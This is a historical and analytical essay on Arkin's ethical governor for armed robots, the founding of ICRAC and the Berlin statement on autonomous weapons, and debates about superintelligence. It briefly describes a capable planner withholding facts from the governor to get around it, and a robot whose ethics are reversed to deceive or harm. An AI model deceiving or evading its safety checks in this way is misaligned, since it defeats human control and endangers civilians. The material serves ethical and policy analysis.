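Arkin first described his design in a 117-page report in 2007. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, called the report fascinating and quoted its description of these first steps as "very preliminary". By 2009 Arkin and two of his students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had a working prototype of the design's central part, the ethical governor, a software component that checks each lethal action a robot proposes against coded rules and blocks any that break them. Arkin named it after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines, which reduces the steam supply when the engine runs too fast.

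The governor sits between the robot's controller, which chooses an action, and its actuators, which carry it out. Engineers could add it to an existing robot. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner define its job formally in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. Let *ρ* be the controller's proposed response to a situation. If *ρ* belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, ∅, so that the weapon does not fire, or with an acceptable alternative. Otherwise *ρ* goes through to the actuators. The difficult part is determining whether *ρ* belongs to the set.

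The software first turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into short statements of fact, such as "the target is inside the area where the robot may attack". It then fetches the rules that apply. Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation, and consists of a logical formula, a description that an operator can read, and a switch that makes it active or inactive. The laws of war supply prohibitions, which stay in the robot's long-term memory and can be changed only if two people authorise it. The rules of engagement, a military's orders about when its forces may fire in a particular campaign, supply both prohibitions and obligations, which operators load for each mission.

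The check runs only while a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It has four steps:

1. The software checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The sensors give each identification a score, *λ*, which must reach a threshold, *τ*, that people set before the mission. If the score is too low, the robot holds its fire and may move to get a better look.
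2. The software tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, the robot does not attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. The software looks for an active obligation that requires the attack. If it finds none, the robot does not attack, even though nothing forbids it.
4. The software searches for a weapon, and a position from which to release it, that will keep collateral damage acceptable. If there is no such combination, the robot does not attack.

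Because the prohibitions come first, an order to attack cannot override a law of war. The obligation in step 3 is stricter than the law of war, which allows soldiers to shoot enemy combatants but does not always require them to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that they wanted people to state in advance exactly what the robot must attack, so that it would be clear who was responsible. A drawback is that the robot must attack a sleeping enemy whom a soldier might decide to let live, if an obligation covers the man, no prohibition protects him and the expected damage is acceptable.

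The design also assumes that the controller does not work against the governor. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software, so that the planner can look for another way to carry out the mission. This is useful with a simple planner, but a much more capable one might find that the easiest way to carry out the mission was to withhold certain facts from the governor. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about machines of that kind, whereas Arkin was designing for a planner that could not do this. Arkin presented the mathematics of his design at the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008, so he had some contact with people who hoped to build more general machines.

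### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In each scenario, a drone flew a set route, looking for groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two designated "kill zones". The team programmed the controller to attack every enemy it recognised, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one scenario, which the team modelled loosely on a real event, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. Among the governor's rules is a prohibition, which the team derived from the laws of war, on attacking cultural property. Its formula is:

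TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The formula prohibits an attack when the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The software has already recorded that the target is a group of soldiers, that the robot has identified it, and that it is inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark, because the team counted the cemetery as one. Both conditions are met, so the governor blocks the attack at step 2 without checking for an obligation. The drone continues on its route, and the commander receives the reason for the refusal.

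The refusal depends on the cemetery, not the funeral. If the same mourners were carrying the coffin along a road a mile away, the formula would be false and this rule would not protect them. A programmer could add a rule about funerals, but the robot would then have to recognise one. Sharkey had raised the same difficulty with his example of insurgents burying their dead.

A second scenario tested the search for an acceptable weapon. An enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out every attack, and an obligation requires the drone to attack enemy convoys, so the governor has to compare the expected damage with the target's military importance. It uses a table that ranks targets from 1 to 5. Rank 1 justifies no collateral damage, rank 2 a low level, and rank 5 even a high level. The team invented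 these values, and a human has to assign each target its rank.

The team also invented figures for the weapons. A 500-pound bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, but could kill noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had only a 20 per cent chance, but could kill noncombatants only within 20 feet. The software began with the most effective weapon and searched for the release position that would do the least harm. It found one from which the bomb would spare the hospital and the apartment building, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the attack because that harm was acceptable for a target of that rank.

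Arkin's team based this step on Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not intend them. But the software tries a weaker weapon only if the stronger one has no acceptable release position. Once it had found a position for the bomb, it did not check whether a missile would have spared the taxi. A commander might still prefer the bomb, because the missile would probably fail. The software, however, selects the bomb because it tries the stronger weapon first, without anyone weighing the passengers' lives against the better chance of destroying the convoy.

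In the demonstrations, the rules gave consistent results when the facts were correct. Each demonstration started with a target that the drone had already identified correctly, so none of them tested whether a robot would get the facts right. The team also did not compare the robot with soldiers in the same situations. Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than people therefore remained a hypothesis. He described the prototype to Weng as a proof of concept and never claimed that it was the best way to build such a system.

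### Simulated guilt and accepted responsibility

Arkin expected the governor to make mistakes, so he added a component, the ethical adaptor, that limits the robot after one. The adaptor keeps a number that Arkin's team called guilt, although they say the robot does not feel anything. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast. If the damage is much worse than expected, the number rises, and it cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the software disables the robot's weapons, beginning with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can no longer attack, though it can still carry out reconnaissance.

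In a demonstration, a robot drops a bomb that it expects to harm no civilians. The bomb kills two and badly damages a building. The team had set the maximum at 100 and chosen the other values arbitrarily. Each death added 1 point. Civilian casualties one level above what the target justified added 50, and structural damage one level above added 25. The team then multiplied the sum by 0.75, because the mission was moderately important:

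0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) ≈ 58

If the target had been important enough to justify all this damage, and the robot had foreseen it, the same two deaths would have added only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. Whatever the exact numbers, the adaptor responds mainly to harm beyond what the target justified, so a robot that kills civilians within the permitted level could continue for a long time.

The other addition, the responsibility advisor, was Arkin's answer to Sparrow. Before a mission, the operator must read each obligation that could lead the robot to kill and tick a box to accept it. The operator also confirms that he has had the necessary training and reviews what ethicists thought of similar missions. During the mission, a human can order the robot not to fire, or can override its refusal to fire. Two people must approve such an override, and military lawyers receive a record of it. Arkin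 hoped this would discourage soldiers from ordering illegal attacks.

Arkin agreed with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for a robot's actions, but thought engineers could arrange for this. He pointed out that cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships, already use some autonomy, and that most people do not consider them unethical. He also had an answer to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, but had conceded that people can inspect and correct a machine that stores its rules as explicit symbols. Arkin and his colleagues chose this kind of machine. They kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the ethical components and did not allow the rules to change during a mission. Responsibility could then rest with the people who designed, commanded and deployed the robot.

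Arkin's design avoids Sparrow's responsibility gap by making the robot less capable than the machine Sparrow imagined. Sparrow's aircraft bombs prisoners for reasons of its own, whereas Arkin's robot acts only on rules that people wrote. But explicit rules do not make the whole robot predictable. It still needs a detector to decide whether a shape on a video is a man with a rifle, and engineers usually build such detectors by training a program on examples. If the detector makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, the operator has accepted responsibility for the resulting death even though the rule was correct.

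### How certain the robot has to be

Arkin's team called it a major assumption that a robot could identify its targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. They admitted that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected robots to become better at it than people. Even with a detector that seems good, a robot can fail badly, because its accuracy in identifying targets also depends on how many of the people present are combatants.

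Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot patrols a town of 1,000 people. One person in 50 is a combatant, so there are 20 combatants and 980 civilians. The detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both groups. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants, but also 5 per cent of the civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, only 19 are combatants:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28 per cent

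With the same detector, the result changes completely as the mix of people changes. These figures are also invented:

| Combatants per 1,000 people | Combatants the detector flags | Civilians the detector flags | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |

The bottom row resembles the war for which Arkin designed the governor, where almost every civilian has left. The top row is closer to the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The robots' safety therefore depends on his restriction on where armies should use them, but none of the four steps enforces it.

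Whether the governor would prevent the deaths in the top row depends on what the certainty score means. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent. If engineers set the score to how often the detector is right, all 68 people receive a score of 95 per cent and pass step 1. The software then records each of them as an identified combatant, so a prohibition on shooting civilians would not protect the 49 who are civilians.

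If the score is instead the probability that a particular person is a combatant, given how rare combatants are in the town, each of the 68 people scores 28 per cent and the robot does not fire. The governor is safe only if its score accounts for this rarity. Arkin's team expected the robot to combine its evidence probabilistically but had not settled on a method, so the design allows such a score without guaranteeing it. Calculating the score also requires an estimate of how many combatants are in the area. The robot cannot get this estimate by looking at one person, and an estimate made before the mission will be wrong if families start coming home.

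Even with the right score, a robot that never fires is of little use to an army. For the robot to be 95 per cent sure of a target in this town while still finding 95 per cent of the combatants, its detector could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 980. Arkin's better answer is that the robot can wait and look again. Two looks that both indicate a combatant would raise the probability from 28 to 88 per cent, and three would raise it to 99 per cent, provided that the errors are independent, which they often would not be. A child carrying an empty rifle looks armed from every angle, so three looks would be little better than one.

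A soldier who judged by appearance alone, was right 95 per cent of the time and shot everyone he took for a combatant would do just as badly as the robot. But a soldier in a town usually has more to go on, such as whether someone is shooting at him. An army could also program a robot to wait until someone shot at it. That robot would be safer, but it might return fire at a crowd.

The adaptor offers limited protection against this kind of mistake. It can act only after somebody has died, and a robot that mistook a civilian for a combatant may also count the body as a combatant's. In the team's demonstration, forces on the ground discovered the two dead civilians.

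### What Sharkey and Matthias objected to

Arkin and Sharkey both spoke at the Royal United Services Institute in February 2008, and they disagreed less about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Sharkey's main objection was that robots could not tell civilians from combatants, and Arkin listed this among the "daunting problems remaining". Arkin thought the problem was a reason for more research, while Sharkey thought armies would deploy the robots long before anyone solved it.

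Arkin was optimistic because of faster computers, more sensors and networks that would share data from many viewpoints. These would help a robot see a child's rifle, but not understand that somebody had forced the child to carry it. Arkin's narrow missions avoid some of these cases, since there should be few children in a deserted battle zone. Sharkey's objection then becomes one about armies, which might still use the weapon in a later war where civilians were present.

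The table of acceptable damage illustrates Sharkey's other objection, that proportionality has no objective measure. One person has already decided how much harm each rank of target justifies, another ranks the target, and Arkin's software looks up the answer without measuring proportionality itself. A person still judges what is proportionate, but does so before anyone knows that there will be a taxi beside the convoy.

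Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, attacked the idea of a governor itself. Matthias argued that the comparison with a steam engine is dangerously misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of an engine wants its governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army that owns a robot also wants to win, and the people whom the governor protects may be on the other side. Matthias also objected that morality involves conscience and dissent, and is not a matter of correcting deviations from a standard action. For example, the robot has no way to decide that it would rather not shoot a sleeping enemy.

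He was blunter in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. The title comes from his remark that we would have to be talking about an alternative universe for autonomous war robots to be justifiable. He pointed out that the Army had paid for Arkin's research, and said it was no wonder that Arkin reported successes. The funding is a reason to read the results carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. The Army would probably have spent more than $300,000 if it had wanted to buy reassurance, and Arkin himself called the results preliminary.

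Matthias also claimed that the rules of engagement contradict one another. Arkin's book quotes rules from the war in Kosovo that protect civilians but also, as Matthias read them, make any aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which would include airliners. Arkin's governor tests prohibitions before obligations, so if the robot recognises an airliner as civilian, the rule protecting civilians takes precedence. The contradiction is dangerous only if the robot fails to recognise the airliner, so this objection also depends on how well the robot identifies targets.

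Matthias's question about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Military officials draw up the rules of engagement in private, programmers write them into secret software, and neither the public nor the enemy's civilians can check that the robot will obey them. The safeguards in Arkin's design, such as the two people who approve an override and the lawyers who review it, are all part of the same military. Human soldiers also follow secret rules of engagement, but they can recognise an illegal order and tell a journalist about it later. Matthias wanted independent outsiders to write the moral software, with the whole program open to the public. No army is likely to accept this, because an enemy who could read the code would know where to hide.

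### Ethical robots in the wrong hands

A later experiment raised the possibility that someone might deliberately reverse an ethical robot's rules. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a small humanoid robot to help another robot, which stood in for a person, make the right choice in a simple game. A very small change to the program made the helper compete with its partner or mislead it. Vanderelst and Winfield explained that a robot has to predict what will help or harm people in order to behave ethically, and that anyone who controls it can use the same predictions to do harm. They concluded that engineers could not prevent such misuse alone, and that doing so would require laws and regulation.

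Most of Arkin's governor can only block attacks, so reversing it would leave the army with the robot it had before. But to search for the least harmful release position, the software must estimate how many civilians would die for each position, and someone who wanted to kill as many as possible could use the same estimates. An army that wanted a massacre has simpler methods, but the experiment is a bigger problem for Arkin's hope that a coded conscience would make robots trustworthy, because a buyer or a hacker could change the conscience without changing how the robot looks.

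Alan Winfield, one of the two experimenters, later wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he was no longer sure the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He feared that unscrupulous people would tamper with a robot's ethics even under strong regulation. He gave the example of driverless cars, which far more people could access than military drones.

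Arkin's prototype never ran outside a simulator. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects, and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use the system. In February 2017 he told Weng that the military project had ended around 2010 and that he had never intended to field the system, though he hoped others would use its ideas. He named no army that had done so. By then his laboratory was adapting the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose the ability to show emotion in their faces and may fall out with their carers as a result. The new version takes its rules from occupational therapy guides, and the robot intervenes when patient and carer start shouting at each other.

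## 2009–2010: The founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

By 2009 Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow had read one another's papers and found that they all worried about armed robots. In September they held a two-day meeting in Sheffield, which one of them joined electronically, and founded ICRAC. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues later recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013) that they had "different as well as shared concerns" but all felt that something needed to be done. Governments were not yet discussing among themselves the problems autonomous weapons would cause.

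Sharkey told the journalist Gibson (2010) that his contribution to the group was technical. Altmann knew how states regulate nuclear technology and nanotechnology, and Asaro and Sparrow contributed just-war theory. None of the four was a lawyer, although much of their case rested on the laws of war. Altmann thought legal researchers still had to find out, for example, whether an operator who sees only video images can comply with those laws.

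Altmann gave several reasons for setting up the committee. Armies were putting weapons on more and more uncrewed vehicles, and remote-control attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan were killing many noncombatants. He also worried that computers might soon decide when and whom to kill, the only one of these reasons that concerned autonomous weapons.

### Five points for states to discuss

In their mission statement, the founders called on states to begin discussing arms control for military robots urgently. They proposed that the discussion should consider five points:

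1. the potential of such robots to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
2. a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, since machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people;
3. limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
4. a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons;
5. a ban on developing, deploying and using robot weapons in space.

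Only the ban on autonomous systems concerns machines that choose their own targets, while the limits on "man in the loop" systems cover weapons that people control. Asaro's example of the Predator strikes suggested that the threshold for going to war can fall even when weapons have no autonomy.

The nuclear ban would matter even if a pilot on the ground controlled every drone. Altmann feared that new carriers for nuclear weapons would undermine the treaties that limited the existing ones. The INF Treaty, then still in force, banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A government could build a nuclear drone with such a range and claim that it was not a missile. Almost any weapon in orbit would be uncrewed, even if somebody on Earth aimed it, so a ban on robot space weapons would be close to the general ban on space weapons that peace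 researchers had wanted for decades.

So someone certain that machines would never select targets could still have supported four of the five points. The founders had drawn up an arms control programme, and autonomy was its newest item.

They also had a practical reason for not treating autonomous weapons separately. Sharkey told Gibson that it would become unclear whether a person was flying a drone, only operating its weapons, or doing neither, and that nobody would clarify this. He gave three examples of machines capable of autonomy: Crusher, a ground vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University; Taranis, a drone by the British company BAE; and the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that South Korea had deployed. In each case, the public did not know whether there was a human in the loop.

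*Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots* (Fleming, 2009), New Scientist's report on the founding, also quoted Michael Codner, the director of military sciences at the Royal United Services Institute. Codner conceded that it would be hard to hold the user responsible if robots became unpredictable because they made their own decisions, but he thought this was some way off and that ethics and law had time to cope. This reasonably answers Sparrow's worry about responsibility, but not Sharkey's, which was about much less intelligent weapons. Waiting was also incompatible with Altmann's preventive approach.

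### The vote in Berlin

The founders planned to recruit more members, write a report for the European Parliament and hold a conference in Germany. The conference, a workshop on arms control for robots, took place in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. According to Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots*, the organisers planned to invite most of the scholars, and some of the military researchers and planners, who had written about the ethical, legal or security aspects of uncrewed vehicles. They also planned to invite the Red Cross, some politicians or their staff, and a few campaigning organisations. Bowcott's *Robot warfare* (2010) listed peace activists, military advisers and human rights lawyers among the participants.

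A majority of the participants voted for a joint statement, and 21 people signed it. ICRAC's website dates the vote to October, but an early copy of the statement, Untergrund-Blättle's *Expert Workshop on Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems* (2010), dates it to 22 September, the last day of the workshop. Some participants had to leave early, and others could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. A note at the top of the statement records that participants disagreed about the details of the text and about "the underlying questions of ethics, policy, and political strategy", but it doesn't give the number of votes or the objections. Sharkey admitted afterwards, in remarks quoted in The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots*, that the participants had not reached consensus on every issue, but he thought everyone agreed that states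 had to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots.

The signatories did not all favour the same strategy. Wallach and Allen, the philosophers whose work on moral machines Asaro had read, signed but later argued that a blanket ban would run into trouble over how to define autonomy and how to verify what a robot can do. As a first step, they suggested that the American president issue an order limiting when the country's weapons could begin a lethal attack. Altmann would have gone further than the statement and banned all new armed uncrewed vehicles, including remotely operated ones, if states had been willing to agree.

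### The principle and its exceptions

In 2009 the founders had proposed only that states consider whether machines should be kept from deciding to kill. In Berlin the majority declared it "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon the application of force". Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who presented the first version of the text, explained in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012) that he regarded this as a new principle that did not follow from existing law. The majority added that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any such decision and its foreseeable consequences.

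A footnote applies the new principle to decisions to use lethal force against a person, to injure or incapacitate a person, to start combat between military units, and to start a war. A robot that fires only at other robots would therefore still need a human decision before it opened fire on an enemy unit. So would a robot using a supposedly harmless weapon against a person. Altmann had studied one such weapon, a long-range loudspeaker that at high intensity could permanently damage the hearing of unprotected people within about 50 metres if they were exposed for more than a few seconds.

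Sharkey told Bowcott that manufacturers had begun to talk about a "man on the loop", one person who controls a whole swarm of robots. If that person only watches the swarm and can call it off, the robots still decide whom to attack, which the principle forbids. A harder case is Sparrow's fighter pilot, who decides to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from enemy. The signatories accepted that states would have to negotiate rigorous definitions.

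They also accepted that states might exempt automation that had "long been customary" in weapons and security systems, and automation for which there was a compelling need to protect human life from an immediate threat. The Phalanx gun could qualify on both grounds, because it had defended ships for decades and an incoming missile may leave the crew no time to decide.

The exception for customary weapons widens over time, because armies that use an autonomous weapon for twenty years while diplomats talk can say that it has become customary. A treaty could prevent this with a cut-off date, but the statement contains none. The exception for protecting life is narrower, because the signatories rejected the claim that robots must be able to use force on their own to defend themselves or to win. An automatic gun on a crewed ship protects sailors, but on a ship with nobody aboard it protects only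 the ship, so this exception would not cover it there.

### Limits on weapons that people control

The signatories wanted states to restrict the range, payload, endurance and number of remotely operated weapons, and the development of very small armed machines. Range and endurance determine whether a drone can wait for hours beside another country's airspace and then strike deep inside it. Terrorists could easily hide very small weapons. Steve Wright, who taught applied ethics at Leeds Metropolitan University and spoke at the workshop, told Bowcott that it was naive to think drones would remain in the hands of governments.

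Altmann also wanted every remotely operated weapon to destroy itself if it lost contact with its operator. This would be expensive, but it would stop an army from letting a weapon continue on its own after an enemy jammed its radio link.

The signatories kept the founders' demands on nuclear weapons and space, but limited the proposed nuclear ban to weapons on "new kinds" of autonomous or remotely operated systems. Read literally, the 2009 wording would have banned every nuclear missile, because ballistic missiles have no crew.

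The signatories also addressed the drone strikes directly, writing that sending a vehicle with nobody in it does not give a state the right to violate another state's sovereignty.

### What "the loss of human control" meant

The signatories ended the statement with the hope that their principle would help prevent a nightmare, "so often foretold, of the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. They feared that people would surrender this control to "an armed, autonomous technology".

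The signatories were writing about control over war, though on its own the phrase could also describe a machine that stops obeying its owners. An army can lose control over war even when every one of its robots works as designed. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states keep armed drones facing each other along a border, and that a crew needs ten seconds to approve a shot. If one state lets its drones fire after one second, the other will lose any exchange of fire unless it does the same. Each government's choice is sensible given what the other did, but once both have switched, neither has an advantage, and no person on either side decides whether to start shooting.

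This is why the signatories attacked the argument from military necessity in the same passage and welcomed the possibility that their principle would make armed robots less effective, "particularly against each other". If both states keep their crews in charge, both act more slowly and neither is at a disadvantage. The signatories also wrote that faster warfare was already making it harder for people to make responsible decisions. A crew that has only half a second to approve each shot has also lost control, even if its approval is formally required.

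The software in this example needs no goals of its own and never resists being switched off. Yudkowsky feared a superintelligence that would take control from people who wanted to keep it, whereas the Berlin signatories expected people to give it away. Control would still be hard to recover, since a state that put its crews back in charge would be vulnerable to a neighbour that had not done the same. The phrase "so often foretold" shows that the signatories knew of older prophecies about machines taking over, but they named none, so it could refer to films as easily as to Good.

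The weakness of their solution is that states could cheat. A state would gain a great deal by secretly letting its drones fire first, and it could do this by changing software that no inspector sees. The signatories called their principle verifiable but did not explain how states would verify it. One possibility is to make armies record the sensor and control data around each attack, so that outsiders can check whether a person gave the order, but they could check only after the attack had begun. Inspectors can count and measure drones much more easily, which is another reason to limit the ones that people control.

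### Who signed and who paid

The 21 signatories came mostly from ethics and from peace and security research. The ethicists included Sparrow, Asaro, Allen, Wallach, Wright and Lambèr Royakkers of Eindhoven. Altmann's colleagues in security research worked at institutions such as the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Sharkey and Hans-Dieter Burkhard, who worked on artificial intelligence at Humboldt University in Berlin, had technical backgrounds. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster, also signed, as did a journalist and a consultant to charities.

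Ten of the 21 signatories were based in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. None were based in Russia, China or Israel, whose governments would have to join any agreement for it to work. None listed an affiliation with the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. This supports the view that the two groups were working separately, although affiliations don't show what people had read.

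The field was small. Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, the Austrian volume in which the four founders gave interviews, also included Armin Krishnan, a signatory from the University of Texas at El Paso, and Allen.

The German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker foundation in Britain, funded the workshop. The German foundation was also funding Altmann's eighteen-month research project on armed uncrewed systems. Readers who are cautious about Arkin's results because of his Army grant have a similar reason to be cautious about the Berlin statement, given its support from a peace foundation.

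ICRAC still had only its four founders when Altmann gave his interview in 2010. Several people joined after the workshop, and ICRAC's *Guardian* page describes Wright as a member. The committee later gained members with expertise in international law, which the founders had lacked. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC to discuss how autonomous weapons related to the laws of war.

### Fruitcake professors

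British technology journalists had been making fun of Sharkey for some time. In February 2008, The Register's *AI prof* (2008) reported his warning about terrorists with robots under the headline "The robot terrorists are coming! Aiee!". After the Berlin workshop, the same website called the participants "fruitcake fear-profs". Its writer wrote that Sharkey held an actors' union card, that Asaro had made a film about robots and love, and that nobody serious had paid attention to any of this.

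The article jokes about the founders' careers, but it ends with an objection that bears on their argument. The writer suggested that if American drones stopped flying, crewed bombers would replace them and kill far more people. Human beings had made the decisions at Dresden and in the fire raids on Tokyo. Arms manufacturers were making a similar comparison in earnest, telling people that their drones always had a man in the loop and were far less indiscriminate than the saturation bombing of the Second World War.

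Altmann agreed that a drone that can both watch and shoot may aim more precisely and react when the scene changes. But he compared drones with soldiers on the ground, who can check identities, search for weapons and arrest people, whereas an armed drone can only shoot. The right comparison depends on what an army would do without drones, which varies from war to war.

The point about Dresden is harder to dismiss. In September 2009, the month the founders met, a NATO officer in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz and the people around them. According to press accounts Altmann had read, the pilots had offered several times to fly over first and scare the people away. People were in control throughout, and Altmann thought armed drones would probably have made no difference. The Berlin principle would not have prevented the attack either. It ensures only that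 someone can be held accountable, and states often choose not to do so, as with Dresden, for which no Allied officer stood trial.

The New York Times, however, reported the workshop's demands seriously on 27 November 2010, in an article that ICRAC keeps in extract. As an example of the danger, it describes a gun that fires without a human. Such a gun can shoot an attacker faster than a soldier would, but without a soldier's attention to the subtler facts of the situation.

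Governments had hardly responded when Altmann was interviewed that year. Armed forces did invite committee members to their conferences, and the few researchers who had written about the dangers of armed robots were supportive. Altmann said that most researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had not yet taken up the problem.

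## 2009–2015: What the campaigners said about superintelligence

In the month before ICRAC's first meeting, Sharkey twice told journalists that he did not expect intelligent machines to take over the world. At a press briefing on armed robots in early August 2009, he said that super-intelligent robots like those in the *Terminator* films were not the danger. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported that he feared people would give "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, a danger he thought was "here today rather than in some distant future". He discussed this further in a New Scientist interview, *Why AI is a dangerous dream*, published on 29 August.

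### A dangerous dream

The magazine asked Sharkey whether machines were capable of intelligence. He answered that nothing built so far suggested they were capable of the kind of intelligence animals have. He attributed the intelligence to the programmer and said machines had no will or desire, "so why would they 'want' to take over?" A sympathetic blog post, World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009), quotes these answers at length. Sharkey also dismissed the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec as fairy tales.

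Sharkey was more cautious about the nature of the mind. He said that people who think the mind works by computation are making an assumption, and that it "could be a physical system that cannot be recreated by a computer". Thinking as Profession's *Noel Sharkey on AI* (2009) quotes this remark in order to attack it. But if the nature of the mind is an open question, a computer might one day match a mind, so Sharkey's doubt about computation does not justify his confidence that machines would never take over. That confidence presumably came more from his thirty years of work in AI, during which he had seen how little the machines could do.

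Sharkey called AI a dangerous dream because he thought people would believe in it too soon. He compared roboticists to the automaton makers who, since Hero of Alexandria, have used tricks to make their machines seem alive. Modern robots that recognise emotions and move silicone faces do the same, and he wished researchers would admit to being tricksters. If the public mistook the tricks for real intelligence, he expected war, policing and the care of vulnerable people to pass to machines with "no possibility of empathy, compassion or understanding", according to the extract in Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence*.

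Sharkey's rejection of superintelligence was thus part of his case against robot weapons. A general who believes that machines will soon be as clever as people will be more willing to let them choose targets. In February 2008 Sharkey had said that military plans rested on "a mythical view of AI", in a New Scientist report that CounterVortex reposted as *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*. In August 2009 he told Times Higher Education that the military had got its view of AI from science fiction. On this reasoning, a campaigner who warned the public about superintelligence would strengthen the belief that made armies trust robots.

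Sharkey was sceptical before the campaign began, so he did not adopt the view to help it. Mind Hacks' *Noel Sharkey on robot intelligence* (2005) describes an Australian radio interview about his life, given before he began to work on weapons. It says that he began to wonder about the limits of the mind after an LSD trip and had since "mused on what kind of thinking is beyond computers". He still held the view once the campaign was under way. The programme notes for BBC Radio 4's *The Life Scientific*, which interviewed him in January 2013, begin by saying that robots "probably won't take over the world" and report that he now thinks AI is a dangerous dream.

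### How LessWrong received the interview

LessWrong is a discussion site that Yudkowsky had helped to start earlier in 2009, and many of its readers shared his worry about superintelligence. In September one of them posted a link to Sharkey's interview in *open thread september 2009* (2009), a page for miscellaneous discussion. Other readers voted the comment down, and its writer added a note saying that he strongly disagreed with the interview and had posted the link only because he thought people should know about a popular opposing view.

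One reader replied that others on the site should treat the claim that a computer cannot recreate the mind like a proof that 2 equals 1. He then read the interview so that the others would not have to, and found only familiar scepticism. Another reader at first saw no difference between a mind and a computer, then suspected that Sharkey believed in a non-physical soul, and finally wondered whether Sharkey meant that continuous physical processes can do things that step-by-step computation cannot.

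One reader argued in support of Sharkey. Philosophers have not agreed on what makes a physical object carry out a particular computation, and according to one argument even a clock carries out every computation. If so, nobody could be sure that a program was doing the same thing as a brain. Another reader replied that he had already solved this problem.

One reply came from a reader who had expected to agree with Sharkey. From the title, this reader thought that Sharkey might be arguing, like Yudkowsky, that nobody should build a general AI until they could prove that it would be friendly. Instead, the reader found an argument like those made against flying machines in 1903, that because nobody had done it, there must be some basic reason why nobody could.

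The two circles therefore knew of each other by the month ICRAC was founded, and each thought the other was wrong about machines. But they were mostly discussing different things. None of these replies dealt with robot soldiers. One reader quoted Sharkey's line about machines without empathy and took it as a claim about the nature of mind. Sharkey attacked Kurzweil and Moravec, who looked forward to superhuman machines. He asked why a machine would want power, but Bostrom's paperclip machine would take power without wanting it in any sense that requires feelings.

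"Thinking as a Profession" raised a better objection to Sharkey than most of those on LessWrong. It conceded that a simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet, but pointed out that a simulated abacus gives the same answers as a real one and a simulated chess player can beat a person. A commenter defended Sharkey by noting that he had written "recreated", not "simulated". This is a fair defence of what he said about sentience, which may be more like rain, but choosing a target is more like chess. A program that only simulates a decision can still kill the person it selects if it controls a real gun.

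### Bishop's reply to Hawking

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI, once people had developed it, "would take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This was Good's intelligence explosion, now described by someone famous, and it made headlines for a week.

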